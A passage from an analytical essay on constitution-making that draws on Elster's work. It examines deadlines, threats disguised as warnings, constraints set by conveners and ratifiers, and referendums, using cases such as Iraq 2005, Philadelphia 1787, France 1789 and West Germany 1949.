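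This is decent evidence that Sunni negotiators could have moved, but weaker evidence that the other parties would have met them. Morrow also took part in the process he is judging, and his institute had recommended broad participation in it. In a later, gloomier account, he describes the Sunni members' month on the committee as half-hearted and puts more blame on earlier decisions, especially an electoral law that treated all Iraq as a single district. With separate provincial districts, Sunni areas would have elected their own members even on a low turnout, and the drafters would not have had to spend months finding substitutes. The deadline worsened an existing exclusion of Sunni Arabs.

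### Norway in 1814 and France in 1958

Norway's assembly opened on 10 April 1814 and finished on 17 May, little more than five weeks later. Elster's chapter on it, in his volume with colleagues, is titled "A race against time". The Norwegians wanted a constitution and a king of their own before the Swedish crown prince, Bernadotte, returned from the continent.

The framers faced a real deadline and also felt urgency. On 12 April the assembly adopted rules that barred it from discussing any subject not announced the day before. On 16 April it adopted a proposal on the day someone made it, although several speakers objected. The framers also didn't have time to find out how other powers viewed their country's independence.

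Yet speed probably helped Norway's framers. After a brief war that summer, the Swedes accepted the existing constitution as the basis for a settlement. If the framers had still been debating in August, they would have had no finished text to defend. Norway could have lost its constitution by missing its deadline, whereas Iraq's interim constitution would have stayed in force during an extension.

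France prepared and adopted its 1958 constitution in about four months. In early June, soon after the paratroopers' landing in Corsica, parliament authorized Charles de Gaulle to prepare it. Voters approved it in September, and it came into force in October. De Gaulle had set out nearly all its principles in a 1946 speech at Bayeux, with the referendum as the main exception. His advisers therefore spent the summer turning an existing plan into articles, while Iraq's drafters had to argue about the plan itself.

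Having one author also helped the parts fit together. De Gaulle wanted every institution to serve a strong executive. Descartes had made the same argument about Sparta, which he thought prospered because one man had devised all its laws to serve one end. But one person's plan also contains that person's blind spots. Elster believes that de Gaulle was so preoccupied with the harm political parties had done in earlier republics that he neglected what they contribute to democracy.

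De Gaulle's long preparation also did not help his colleagues foresee how the text would work. Article 49(3) lets a government stake its survival on a bill, which then passes without a vote unless the National Assembly brings the government down. Michel Debré, de Gaulle's main legal adviser, said that governments would use it only in exceptional circumstances. Paul Reynaud, a former prime minister, expected it to be a "paper wall" with no effect. The article became one of the government's main tools for passing laws. More months of drafting might not have helped, since both men had studied the article and still misjudged it.

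Norway's drafters also had a head start. Christian Magnus Falsen, who led the drafting committee, had already written a complete draft with Johan Gunder Adler, using foreign constitutions as models. Preparation therefore seems to be part of why these two quick processes went fairly well.

But Weimar also had a prepared draft, which the jurist Hugo Preuss had begun in November 1918, about three months before the assembly met. In Iraq, the Kurdish parties brought draft texts, a list of points on which they would not yield, and experienced foreign advisers, while the Sunni negotiators had no clear common position until August. A head start makes a fast process more orderly, but it doesn't make it fairer, because when time is short the people who already have a text gain power over those who are still working out what they want. In Norway and France, one side did most of the preparing and also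 controlled the process, so the quick result mainly reflected its views.

### Longer drafting and independent courts

Case histories can't settle how much time matters in general. In *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, Aydin-Cakir (2023) tested whether the time spent making a constitution affects the independence of courts, using the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018.

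Each constitution received one point for each of six guarantees:

- it mentions judicial independence explicitly
- judges of the constitutional court serve for life
- a judicial council or at least two other actors take part in appointing them
- removing judges is either impossible or requires a demanding procedure
- judges can lose their posts only for crimes, misconduct or similar causes
- nobody can cut their salaries, or the courts have their own budget.

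The average score was 2.56. Aydin-Cakir measured duration in months, from the drafting body's election, appointment or first meeting to parliament's ratification. The statistical model also controlled for who led the process, whether there was a referendum, ethnic diversity, the regime's age, and the country's present and past levels of democracy.

Constitutions that took longer to draft tended to have more guarantees. For a typical country where the executive led the process and a referendum followed, the estimated chance of a high score was 24 percent after one month of drafting and almost 60 percent after five years. Ten extra months added about five percentage points. In a second model, a constitution written in a few months had about two guarantees, one written in three years almost three, and one written in six years four. These effects are modest, since most countries spend much less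 than three years on drafting.

Aydin-Cakir treats time as only part of the cause. In this account, drafting takes longer when power is evenly spread, because nobody can dictate the terms, and a long process gives citizens and rival parties time to build trust. Aydin-Cakir compares Egypt, where Islamists dominated an eight-month process in 2012, with Tunisia, where drafting took two years instead of the expected one and included several published drafts and 44 public meetings. If the balance of power explains both the length of the process and the strong courts, giving a dominant party another year would achieve little.

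Causation could also run in the other direction. Drafters who want independent courts have more to negotiate, because they must agree on who appoints judges, who can remove them and who pays them. A ruler who wants weak courts can leave most of this out and finish early. Long, detailed constitutions also probably take longer to write and contain more guarantees of every kind, and the model does not control for length. Its design cannot distinguish these explanations from a real benefit of having more time.

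Another problem is that the sample includes only each country's most recent constitution, so it leaves out any that have been replaced. Egypt replaced its 2012 constitution in 2014, so the article's own example of a hurried text does not belong in the sample. If hurried constitutions fail more often, those that remain in the sample are mainly the more durable ones.

The index also measures only what constitutions promise on paper. Tunisia never set up the constitutional court that its 2014 constitution required, and President Kais Saied replaced that constitution in 2022. Aydin-Cakir says that the study is about what constitutions contain and makes no claim about how courts behave afterwards.

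### What a deadline is good for

Elster worries about haste, but he still recommends that assemblies work under a time limit. Without one, drafting can drag on for years. India's assembly finished more than two years after its self-imposed deadline, and Nepal's extended its own term four times. Delay may suit the people in power, as it apparently did in Myanmar, where the generals governed for 17 years while the drafting continued.

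A deadline can also produce the cost of delay that bargainers need. In the earlier example of two parties that disagreed about the electoral system, a party got 40 if it gave in and 60 if the other side did, which had a 10 percent chance of happening in the coming month. Now suppose that talks end in a month and that each party gets only 20 if they fail. Holding out is then worth

0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 20 = 24,

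and giving in, at 40, is much better.

The deadline doesn't have to be completely firm. Let *p* be the chance that someone will extend the talks, in which case the party can still give in later and take 40. Holding out is then worth

0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × (40*p* + 20(1 − *p*)) = 24 + 18*p*.

This exceeds 40 only if *p* is above about 89 percent, so a party has to be nearly certain of an extension before it can safely ignore the date.

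However, a deadline puts pressure only on those who would suffer if the talks failed. If a party would get 38 from failure instead of 20, holding out until a firm deadline is worth 0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 38 = 40.2, slightly more than giving in. The agreement then tends to favour whoever can best manage without one. Iraq's Kurds were in a strong position both because they had governed themselves in practice since 1991 and because they had prepared.

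Whoever sets a deadline should also choose when the clock starts. Iraq's interim constitution allowed about six and a half months for drafting but fixed a calendar date, so the time the parties spent forming a cabinet used up almost half of that period. If the same period had started on 8 July, when the Sunni members first attended, it would have lasted until late January 2006, still within the 15 February limit in Article 61(F).

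Separating the deadline for reaching agreement from the date for adopting the text would also help. Negotiators could still have a firm limit, and other people would have a few weeks to compare the finished articles with one another, as someone needed to do at Weimar. Iraq's ordinary assembly members were legally responsible for writing the constitution, but they could not see any draft of it between 8 and 22 August.

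## Bargaining under threat from soldiers, crowds and foreign powers

Being able to wait gives a delegate power that no assembly's rules provide. In a crisis, such power usually has other sources too, such as soldiers near the hall, a crowd that somebody can call out, or a foreign government with an interest in the result. Delegates backed by these forces can win points without having the arguments or the votes. While the Frankfurt assembly was at work in 1848, rioters murdered one of its prominent conservative members. Spain's framers in 1978 had to reckon with Franco's old army and with Basque terrorists. In France in 1958, the prospect of a military revolt helped de Gaulle impose his plan.

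### Persuading, trading votes and threatening

Delegates who can't persuade one another can trade votes, each giving way on the issues he cares less about. The Spanish framers traded extensively over the Church, regional self-government and economic policy, and reached broad agreement. Vote trading requires several important issues. In Czechoslovakia the future of the federation overshadowed every other issue, so neither side had anything comparable to offer.

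A vote trade contains a small threat, since each delegate can withhold his vote, but the assembly's own rules give every delegate that power. Elster treats bargaining backed by troops or crowds as a separate mechanism because their power exists independently of the assembly.

Elster (2005) explains in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 essay, that people judge an argument by its validity and a threat by its credibility. Threats are hard to make credible because a speaker has to carry one out only after it has failed, when doing so usually leaves him worse off. A rational opponent who sees this will ignore the threat.

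Speakers can get round the problem by turning the threat into a warning. In Elster's terms, a threat is a statement about what the speaker will do, while a warning is about what will happen whatever the speaker does. A union leader makes a threat if he says he will call a strike, and gives a warning if he says he won't be able to hold his members back. The employer may suspect that he could hold them back, but the leader knows the members better. Some writers use the terms differently and say that a householder who tells a burglar she will call the police is giving a warning, because she has every reason to do it.

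Suppose refusing the union's demand saves the employer 10 and a strike would cost him 50. He should give in if refusing raises the chance of a strike by more than 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percentage points. If he is sure the leader would never call such a costly strike, a threat to call one won't move him. But a warning that the leader can't stop the members from striking can work even if the employer thinks it is probably false, because a 25% chance that it is true is enough to pass the 20-point threshold.

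A warning also sounds like an argument, because a forecast is a claim about facts. That makes it less embarrassing than an open appeal to force in an assembly whose members are supposed to talk about the common good.

Elster suspects that disguising threats as warnings does more harm than good. Some people can't do it. An employer, for example, can hardly describe a lockout as beyond his control. The disguise therefore shifts power towards those who can use it, and there is no reason to expect fairer results. A leader may also stir up his followers to make his warning true and then be unable to calm them.

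### Bedford and Morris in Philadelphia

The Federal Convention of 1787 met behind closed doors with no army outside, yet the small states' demand for an equal vote in the Senate led to talk of war. According to Madison's notes for *Saturday, June 30*, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that the large states did not dare dissolve the Confederation, and that if they did, the small ones would "find some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". He added at once that he did not mean to intimidate anyone and was describing "a natural consequence". Concordia University Irvine's account of the day also quotes him as telling the other delegates, "I do not, gentlemen, trust you." Rufus King of Massachusetts replied that he was grieved that the thought of a foreign alliance had entered Bedford's heart.

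Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered the following week, in a speech in Madison's notes for *Thursday, July 5*. "This country must be united," he said. "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." He predicted that the stronger side would then treat the weaker as traitors, and that hangings would follow the fighting. Morris called the talk of foreign powers a threat but presented his own remarks as a forecast.

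Both sides retreated the same day. Bedford explained that the small states would not invite foreign nations in, but that if the large states broke up the union, nations with claims on the country would step in for their own reasons. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina said that Morris had only pointed out the probable consequences of anarchy. William Paterson of New Jersey said that the sword and the gallows were unlikely to convince anyone.

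A committee had proposed that morning to give each state an equal vote in the Senate, in return for representation by population in the House, which alone could originate money bills. The convention adopted the compromise on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Elbridge Gerry, whose vote helped divide the Massachusetts delegation, disliked the plan, but he expected that without a compromise some states would secede, and he feared that "some foreign sword will probably do the work for us".

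Gerry's speech is good evidence that fear of a break-up affected the result. It is weaker evidence that Bedford's speech affected it, because the small states could have wrecked the convention just by going home. Madison did not believe that Delaware would seek foreign support, or that any foreign nation would be rash enough to give it.

Delegates from the slave states bargained more bluntly. Elster notes that they hardly tried to defend slavery on moral grounds. They threatened to leave the union and warned that their states might not ratify a constitution hostile to slavery. The warning was hard to dismiss because the delegates could not control what happened at home. Elster thinks they might have had to be less blunt in public.

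### Soviet intervention at the Polish Round Table

Poland's Communist government and the Solidarity opposition negotiated from February to April 1989, after two waves of strikes the year before. Elster reports that the government's negotiators warned that the Soviets were likely to intervene if liberalisation went too far, and that neither side wanted this, but took care not to threaten Solidarity with intervention. The warning presented intervention as a danger that the two sides had to manage together. Solidarity's bargaining power came from the possibility of mass demonstrations by workers.

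The warning was plausible because Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and General Jaruzelski, Poland's leader, had defended his 1981 declaration of martial law as a way to prevent an invasion. But Mikhail Gorbachev had since changed Soviet policy. According to the summary of Elster's collection *The roundtable talks and the breakdown of communism* (1996), a main reason talks took place at all was that the threat of Soviet force had become less credible. So the government was relying on a danger that had already shrunk, though in early 1989 nobody in Warsaw could know by how much.

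The two sides agreed on free elections to a new Senate, but the opposition could compete for only 35 percent of the seats in the main chamber. They also created a strong presidency, which everyone understood was for Jaruzelski. Fear of Soviet intervention could explain why the opposition accepted these terms, but Solidarity also had no idea how popular it was. In June it won all the seats open to it in the main chamber and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. By late August Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity, and the Soviet troops stationed in the country had stayed in their barracks.

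### Troops and crowds in July 1789

In late June 1789 Louis XVI gave in to the Third Estate and told the nobles and clergy to join it in a single assembly at Versailles. He was also bringing regiments to the area around Versailles and Paris, and by early July the deputies understood the threat. Opposing pressure came from Paris, about twelve miles away, where bread was expensive and angry crowds gathered daily.

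On 8 July, the Comte de Mirabeau, a noble whom the Third Estate had elected, asked how the people could not become upset when their only remaining hope was in danger. In an address to the king the next day, he warned more specifically that the soldiers might forget their contract and "remember that by nature they are men". He said the deputies could not guarantee their own conduct either, since passion is contagious and the fear of looking weak might lead them to go too far.

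Formally, these were all warnings. Elster calls the remark about the soldiers self-fulfilling, because Mirabeau may have helped to make the troops unreliable by saying in public that they were. He also had some evidence for the remark, since soldiers of the French Guards had already refused to act against the people, and on 30 June a Parisian crowd had freed several of them from prison.

The Abbé Sieyès, another deputy, pointed out that the Estates of Brittany refused to deliberate with troops within 25 miles. When the assembly asked the king to remove the regiments, he replied that they were there to control Paris. He said that if their presence bothered the deputies, he would gladly move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons and go to Compiègne himself to make communication easier.

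Elster advises that an assembly should meet away from both major cities and soldiers. Moving to Noyon or Soissons would have taken the deputies away from Paris, but the two towns are about sixty miles to the north-east, towards what were then the frontier garrisons, so troops could have followed the deputies there much more easily than a Parisian crowd could. Elster concludes that the assembly could not accept the offer to move without giving up the threat that Paris represented. Mirabeau gave the more dignified reason that the deputies had asked for the troops to leave and had not asked to run away from them.

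On 11 July the king dismissed Jacques Necker, his popular finance minister. When Paris heard the news the next day, crowds clashed with cavalry and began to look for weapons. On 13 July the assembly decided to ask the king again to recall the troops. If he agreed, deputies would take the news to Paris and help to restore order. The offer implied that the unrest would continue if he refused, but he still refused.

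On 14 July, Parisians seized muskets from the Invalides, a military hospital, then went to the Bastille, a fortress and prison, for gunpowder. Mutinous French Guards brought cannon, and the fortress surrendered that afternoon. On the 15th the king came to the assembly and announced that the troops would leave.

The king had heard warnings for a week without giving way. The uprising changed his mind, and his army's behaviour probably did too. Commanders had kept their regiments out of the fighting in Paris, apparently because they doubted the men would obey.

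### Roll calls and the votes of September

Once the troops had withdrawn, no opposing force balanced the crowd's power. The moderates, under Jean-Joseph Mounier, wanted a second chamber and an absolute royal veto, which would let the king block any law permanently. They also wanted the assembly to do most of its work in committees, which Mounier thought would protect deputies from vanity and fear of disapproval. The radical deputy Bouche objected that committees weakened revolutionary ardour. He preferred large meetings, "where souls grow strong and electrified". The assembly compromised on full sessions in the morning and committees in the afternoon, but soon met only in full session.

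The radicals also insisted on roll calls, which let anyone in the hall note who had opposed a radical measure, and lists of names circulated in Paris. Publicity kept threats out of the speeches in Versailles, whereas the delegates in Philadelphia, meeting in secret, had been able to make threats aloud and take them back. But publicity also exposed the Versailles speakers to people who might carry out threats against them.

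At the end of August three radical leaders, Barnave, Duport and Alexandre Lameth, offered Mounier a trade. They would accept the second chamber and absolute royal veto he wanted if the king gave up the right to dissolve the assembly, the second chamber could only delay laws, and conventions met periodically to revise the constitution. Mounier said he refused on principle, but some historians think he refused because he was confident of a majority. The three then threatened to mobilise public opinion against him. On 30 August a crowd set out from Paris to protest against the veto, but the National Guard turned it back.

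On 10 September the deputies rejected a second chamber by 849 votes to 89, with 122 abstaining. The next day they voted 673 to 325 to give the king only a suspensive veto, which could delay a law. Elster, relying on the historian Jean Egret, believes that both results owed much to deputies' fear for their lives.

### How to tell whether a threat decided a clause

Showing that a threat changed the outcome of a vote requires evidence that the vote would have gone differently without it, not just that the threat came first. Private letters in which deputies admit they voted against their convictions can help, as can a comparison of public and secret votes. The case would also be stronger if deputies with homes or families within the crowd's reach changed sides more often than others, or if the assembly reversed its decision once the danger had passed.

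The September votes fit Elster's explanation only in part. Parisians had been protesting mainly against the veto, so fear should have reduced support for the veto more than for the second chamber. Yet 325 deputies publicly supported an absolute veto one day after only 89 had supported a second chamber. There were other reasons to oppose the second chamber: many lesser nobles expected the great court families to fill it, and many commoners saw it as a return to separate estates. Necker, back in office, had also indicated that a suspensive veto would satisfy the king.

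The elections for president of the assembly, which were by secret ballot, provide better evidence of fear. Moderates kept winning them, and Mounier won on 28 September, less than three weeks after the defeat of his programme. This suggests that public votes understated the moderates' support, though a deputy could want Mounier as president without wanting his constitution. Fear probably reduced the vote for both proposals, but it is much less certain that fear decided the outcome of either vote.

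Even perfect records would not always show whether argument or threat changed a vote, because a threat can give a sensible person a good reason to change it. Gerry voted for a compromise he disliked after considering the break-up he feared would happen without it. Whether argument or threat moved him depends partly on who would have been responsible for that break-up.

### What game theory leaves out

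Elster thinks that game theory and bargaining theory can help describe these influences more precisely but can't fully explain them. People in such situations are often too frightened, angry or enthusiastic to act rationally, and they can't easily estimate the odds. He compares constitution-making under these conditions to "the opaqueness of battle". The employer in the earlier example needed to know only whether the risk of a strike exceeded 20 points, but Louis XVI had no good way to estimate the chance that a regiment would refuse to fire. Mounier probably misjudged his majority, and both sides in Poland misjudged the voters.

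A crowd is also hard to use as a bargaining threat, because nobody can raise or lower its anger as needed. Historians disagree about whether radical deputies deliberately inflamed Paris that September so that they could truthfully warn the moderates of the danger. Elster finds it hard to believe that none of them thought of it. On 5 October thousands of Parisian women marched to Versailles over the price of bread, and many pushed into the assembly's hall while Mounier was presiding. That evening the king, who had claimed the right to approve the constitution, accepted the articles already adopted. The next day the crowd took him back to Paris. The assembly followed within two weeks and wrote the rest of the constitution there, but Mounier had gone home to Dauphiné and soon resigned his seat.

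## Limits set before drafting and limits set by ratification

Louis XVI could influence the assembly of 1789 through official powers as well as troops. As its convener, he could set what Elster calls upstream constraints, which are imposed before an assembly starts to deliberate. His claim to approve the constitution was a downstream constraint, because framers who know what a ratifier will accept have to allow for it as they write. Most framers face someone with official powers like these.

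Both the convener and whoever chooses the delegates may give instructions, and they may want different things. In 1789 many French voters gave their deputies binding mandates, which the king disallowed even though some told deputies to vote for giving him an absolute veto. According to Elster and colleagues, the mandates delayed the assembly's early work but probably did not shape its decisions.

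Instructions can concern a constitution's content or the procedure for making it, and the procedure can determine much of the content. If the French estates had voted separately, with one vote each, the nobility and the clergy could have outvoted the Third Estate on everything.

### The instructions of 1787, 1789 and 1948

Most modern assemblies work under few formal limits. Elster therefore concentrates on three that had strict ones.

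| | United States 1787 | France 1789 | West Germany 1948–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Continental Congress | Louis XVI | Western Allies |
| Who chose the delegates | State legislatures (in South Carolina, the governor) | The three estates | State parliaments |
| Instructions on content | Revise the existing Articles of Confederation | Absolute veto for the king (from many voters) | Leave most powers to the states |
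| Instructions on procedure | Submit changes to Congress and the states | Vote by estate (from many voters) | Hold a referendum in each state |
| Who was to approve the text | Congress and every state legislature | The king | The Allies, then voters in two-thirds of the states |
| What happened instead | A new constitution, in force once nine state conventions approved | One vote per deputy and a veto that could only delay laws | Approval by state parliaments, and a stronger centre than the Allies had asked for |

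Congress called the American convention for the "sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", according to The Founders' Constitution's *Resolution of Congress*. Any changes needed approval from Congress and the states, and the Articles required all thirteen state legislatures to agree. The framers instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to specially elected state conventions, and required only nine of them to approve it.

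The change of ratifier was especially important because the constitution took power from the state legislatures, which were therefore unlikely to approve it. The nine-state rule also removed each state's veto. Under the old rule, Rhode Island could have blocked the constitution alone. It had sent no delegates and ratified only in 1790, more than a year after the new government started work.

The framers had a partial defence. *Confederation Congress Calls Constitutional Convention* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024) includes a preamble that gives "a firm national government" as an aim. Madison argued in *The Federalist* No. 40 that if revising the Articles of Confederation could not achieve this aim, the aim should take priority. But he admitted that the convention had departed from its commission on how the Constitution would be ratified.

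Six states had already chosen delegates before Congress tried to limit the convention's scope, according to Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention*, though others wanted Congress to authorise the meeting and set its limits first. When the draft arrived in September 1787, Congress passed it on to the states without endorsing it.

Delaware's legislature ordered its delegates, at their own request, to insist on an equal vote for every state. The order was more effective than anything Congress had demanded, and it let the delegates present their refusal to give way as a fact instead of a threat. Elster and colleagues think it was arguably decisive in forcing the large states to accept equality in the Senate, though other small states were demanding it too.

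The French deputies ignored their voters' mandates on the royal veto and on voting by estate. The king's claim to approve the constitution was harder to ignore, because he was certain to reject any text that gave him no veto. This may help explain why most deputies were willing to give him a weak one. By October, though, he could no longer safely refuse approval.

### Why assemblies usually get their way

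Elster describes the relation between an assembly (the king) and its creators (the kingmaker) with two opposing slogans, that the kingmaker should beware of the king and that the king should beware of the kingmaker. In his three cases the assembly mostly won. He thinks this was predictable in Philadelphia and Paris. A country convenes an assembly because its regime is flawed, and the convener usually belongs to that regime, so the framers have little reason to respect the convener's orders.

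Sieyès turned this into a principle. He argued that anyone who tried to bind a constituent assembly would be one of the powers the constitution was going to regulate, and so would be a judge in its own case. This is a good argument against letting state legislatures decide whether to reduce their own powers.

Other assemblies have kept more closely to the limits set for them. In Norway in 1814, the framers followed the procedure the prince-regent had laid down. A law based on a pact between the government and the opposition limited what Argentina's framers could change in 1994. In 1958 the French parliament ruled out an American-style presidency, which de Gaulle did not want anyway. Iceland's parliament let the constitutional council's draft lapse.

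These cases fit Elster's explanation fairly well. The parties to the Argentine pact still controlled politics when the assembly met, and Iceland's parliament never stopped governing. Norway's prince-regent led the independence movement, and the framers made him king. So a convener who still has power and support can expect the assembly to obey. This is hard to judge in advance, because often the convener's weakness becomes clear only when the assembly defies it.

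Elster has two doubts about his own distinction. The people who convene an assembly usually also decide who must ratify its work, so downstream constraints tend to originate upstream. He also points out that a limit doesn't constrain framers if they can ignore it.

The second doubt is too severe if disobeying a limit has consequences. After Tunisia's revolution in 2011, an unelected body of experts and opposition members tried to commit the future constituent assembly to finishing within a year. Ginsburg and Bisarya report in *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making* that the commitment was only moral, and that the elected assembly decided its mandate would end when it adopted a constitution. The lack of a time limit gave the assembly's opponents an argument against it, and a year and a half after the election they were campaigning to dissolve it.

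Usually, though, an instruction binds framers only if whoever gave it still has some power over them when the text is finished, such as the power to refuse ratification. How strong that power is depends on what would happen after a refusal.

### How a worse fallback weakens the ratifier

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. Applied to a constitution, the model shows that the right to reject a draft may achieve little.

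In a simple example, central power is scored from 0, where the regions decide everything, to 10, where the capital does. The drafters want 9 and the ratifiers want 4. If the ratifiers reject the draft, the country stays at its fallback of 2. The ratifiers prefer whichever outcome is closer to 4, and the fallback is 2 points away, so they will accept any draft from 2 to 6. The drafters therefore propose 6, the closest they can get to 9.

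Now suppose a crisis paralyses the central government and moves the fallback to 0. That is 4 points from what the ratifiers want, so they will accept anything up to 8, and the drafters propose 8. The result is 2 points further from what the ratifiers want than before, even though nobody has changed their mind about the ideal constitution and the ratifiers can still reject the draft.

If the ratifiers want *r* and the fallback *q* lies below it, the most they will accept is

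*r* + (*r* − *q*) = 2*r* − *q*.

For each point the fallback gets worse, the drafters gain a point, until they reach the 9 they want. If the fallback is 4, the ratifiers already have what they want and the drafters can get nothing more. In the other cases, the ratifiers end up as well off as if they had refused, and the drafters keep the whole gain from agreement.

Much of this power comes from the take-it-or-leave-it vote. Ratifiers would change the draft to 4 if they could amend it. When they can count on a second draft, they will compare the first with the second rather than with having no constitution. French voters were in this position in May 1946, because rejecting the draft would lead to the election of a new constituent assembly. Elster and colleagues suggest that voters rejected it partly because it gave so much power to the legislature, which had written it. They accepted a second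 draft in October.

A crisis may also change what the ratifiers want. If fear moves their ideal from 4 to 5 while the fallback stays at 2, they will again accept anything up to 8. The vote alone cannot show whether people accepted a strong government because they had come to want one or because the alternative was worse.

### How West Germans resisted the Allies

The Allies were outsiders to the regime that had failed in Germany. They had defeated it, they occupied the country, and they had reserved the right to approve the new constitution. Elster's explanation for Philadelphia and Paris therefore doesn't apply, yet the West Germans still got much of what they wanted.

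On 1 July 1948 the military governors gave the minister presidents, who headed the state governments, their terms for a constitution. The *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* (1948), on German History in Documents and Images, required them to convene an assembly by 1 September, with about one delegate for every 750,000 people. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, and to protect the states and guarantee individual rights, but also give the central government adequate authority. If the governors were satisfied with the constitution, each state would hold a referendum on it. Approval in two-thirds of the states would bind them all.

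The minister presidents started to resist before the assembly existed. At Koblenz on 10 July they declared that a German constitution must wait until a solution for the whole country was possible. According to *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents* (1948), they proposed instead that a "Parliamentary Council" draft a "basic law", and they left out the referendum. The Americans and the British objected, but the Germans eventually got their way on all three points.

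Elster thinks the Cold War explains much of this. After Communists seized power in Prague in February 1948, the West German framers could argue that a referendum would give Communists an opening for propaganda, and that Communists could easily take over a very decentralised Germany. The framers also exploited disagreements among the Allies and Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation soon.

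British papers from the time confirm that the Allies were divided. According to a commentary printed with *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors*, the three powers first tried to write a detailed list of requirements, each drawing on its own experience of federations. They could not agree, so they settled for a general formula, added whatever details all three could accept, and decided to judge the draft as a whole. This gave the framers room to depart from particular instructions.

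By February 1949 a draft was ready, and it gave the federal government more power than the Allies had wanted, especially over finance. The minutes of a meeting of the governors, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, record the argument that rejecting the draft would lead either to "Allied dictation of the constitution" or to an interruption of the Allies' joint programme for western Germany. The draft's departures from what the Allies wanted did not seem serious enough to justify either outcome. General Robertson, the British governor, added that the two largest German parties had reached their compromise with great difficulty.

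Like ratifiers with a bad fallback, the Allies could say no, but they needed a functioning West German state almost as much as the Germans did. On 2 March they told the Parliamentary Council that they would overlook some of the departures, but they still demanded clearer limits on federal powers and independent revenue for the states.

Birke's *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* recounts that the Social Democrats, led by Kurt Schumacher, rejected these demands on 20 April and that the Allies yielded two days later. The party boasted of its defiance in that summer's election campaign. But the Allied foreign ministers had already agreed on a message with softer terms. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on 21 April Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, asked for the message to be delivered immediately. Schumacher's refusal probably brought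 the concession forward, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

The Germans drafted a compromise within 48 hours of receiving the message, according to a press report from the time, *Agreement on Form of West German State* (Papers Past). The governors, who had secured a federal state, approved the Basic Law on 12 May but reserved control over certain police powers and suspended a provision on Berlin.

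The rule that two-thirds of the states could bind the rest survived from the original instructions. Bavaria's parliament voted against the Basic Law, but Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* notes that the parliament acknowledged the law was valid there too. In 1788 Rhode Island could still stay out, because the American constitution applied only to the states that ratified it.

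### Referendums when people most need a constitution

A referendum is meant to stop framers from writing a constitution for their own benefit. Michel (2016) argues in *Ulysses' bonds* that it fails in uncertain times, when voters most need this protection.

The framers in Michel's model are politicians who decide how tightly the constitution will bind the government. A loose text lets them enrich themselves immediately, while a tight one protects property, which helps the economy grow and makes holding office more rewarding later. Uncertainty makes the framers value these later rewards less, so in a crisis they prefer a looser text.

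The same uncertainty makes voters less demanding. They can accept the draft or wait for another, and they accept if

value of this draft ≥ δ × expected value of the next one.

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a future benefit counts today. It falls as the future becomes less certain.

Suppose voters expect the next draft to be worth 50. A constitution that puts no limits on the government is worth 30 to them, because it at least provides a working state. In calm times, when δ is 0.9, they reject anything worth less than 45. If a crisis lowers δ to 0.5, they accept anything worth 25 or more, including the constitution without limits. The referendum gives them no protection once δ falls to 0.6 (30 ÷ 50). It works best in stable conditions, when framers are more willing to limit the government anyway.

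In *The Process of Constitution-Making*, Michel (2017) tested the idea on 136 constitutional referendums held between 1945 and 2012. On average, 83 percent of voters said yes. If the theory is right, approval should be higher where there is more domestic conflict, which Michel measured with an index of riots, strikes, assassinations and similar events. Missing data reduced the main analyses to between 49 and 88 referendums.

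More conflict was associated with more yes votes, but the link was statistically significant in only one of the five main versions of the analysis, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. It was no longer significant when Michel gave less weight to extreme cases. Even in the version where it was significant, one standard deviation more conflict was associated with only about 2 percentage points more approval (0.00105 × 1,974 ≈ 2.1). Many of the votes may also have been rigged, and only 18 of the usable cases were in democracies.

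Better data might not settle the matter, because the yes vote is a poor measure of how much a referendum constrains framers. In Michel's model, the framers know exactly what voters will accept, so they never propose a draft that voters would reject. Voters therefore approve the draft whether the referendum forced the framers to make large concessions or none.

Michel also looks at the four referendums that failed, in Uruguay in 1980, Albania in 1994, Zimbabwe in 2000 and Kenya in 2005. All four drafts gave the executive strong powers. The conflict index was low before each vote, so Michel concludes that voters rejected these drafts in normal times, as the theory predicts.

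Four cases are weak evidence without a comparison with the other referendums. If 70 percent of all the referendums took place in calm conditions, all four failures would fall in calm conditions by chance about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). "Normal" is also a doubtful label for Albania, which was still replacing its Communist institutions. The index relies on reports in *The New York Times*, which may miss much of what happens in small countries.

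The list of failures seems incomplete too. It leaves out the French vote of May 1946, which came a year after a world war and fits the theory less well. The lowest approval in Michel's data is 4.78 percent, far below the result in any of his four cases, so either the list omits another failure or there is an error.

Kenya's later history is consistent with the theory. In 2010, after violence over a disputed election had killed more than a thousand people, voters accepted a new constitution. But the new text limited the president more than the draft they had rejected, so they may have accepted it just because they thought it was better.

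### Peace agreements and foreign pressure

Referendums mattered less in some recent processes than Elster's account might suggest. Of the seven that Ginsburg and Bisarya studied, only those in Burundi, Ecuador and Kenya required one. Tunisia would have held one only if its assembly had failed to reach the required supermajority, which gave the parties a reason to settle among themselves. Many of the important limits came from agreements that politicians, armed groups or foreign governments made before drafting began.

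In Kosovo, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari led talks in Vienna that settled minority rights and other major questions before anyone knew whether there would be a constitution. The elected assembly formally adopted the text in 2008, but Ginsburg and Bisarya consider its vote meaningless compared with the need for international approval. Kosovo's leaders wanted other countries to recognise its independence, and foreign governments had much less to lose from a breakdown, so the leaders could hardly ignore foreign demands as the West Germans had done.

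Foreign organizations can put pressure on an assembly without giving it instructions. Rating agencies lowered Tunisia's credit rating while its assembly was at work, which put the assembly's members under pressure to finish.

The parties to a peace agreement can enforce it by threatening to leave the process or resume fighting. South Africa also had a court check the final constitution against principles agreed in advance. But a peace process can produce several agreements. Nepal's parties and armed movements signed at least five between 2005 and 2008, counting the interim constitution, and each group could later appeal to whichever one supported its demands.

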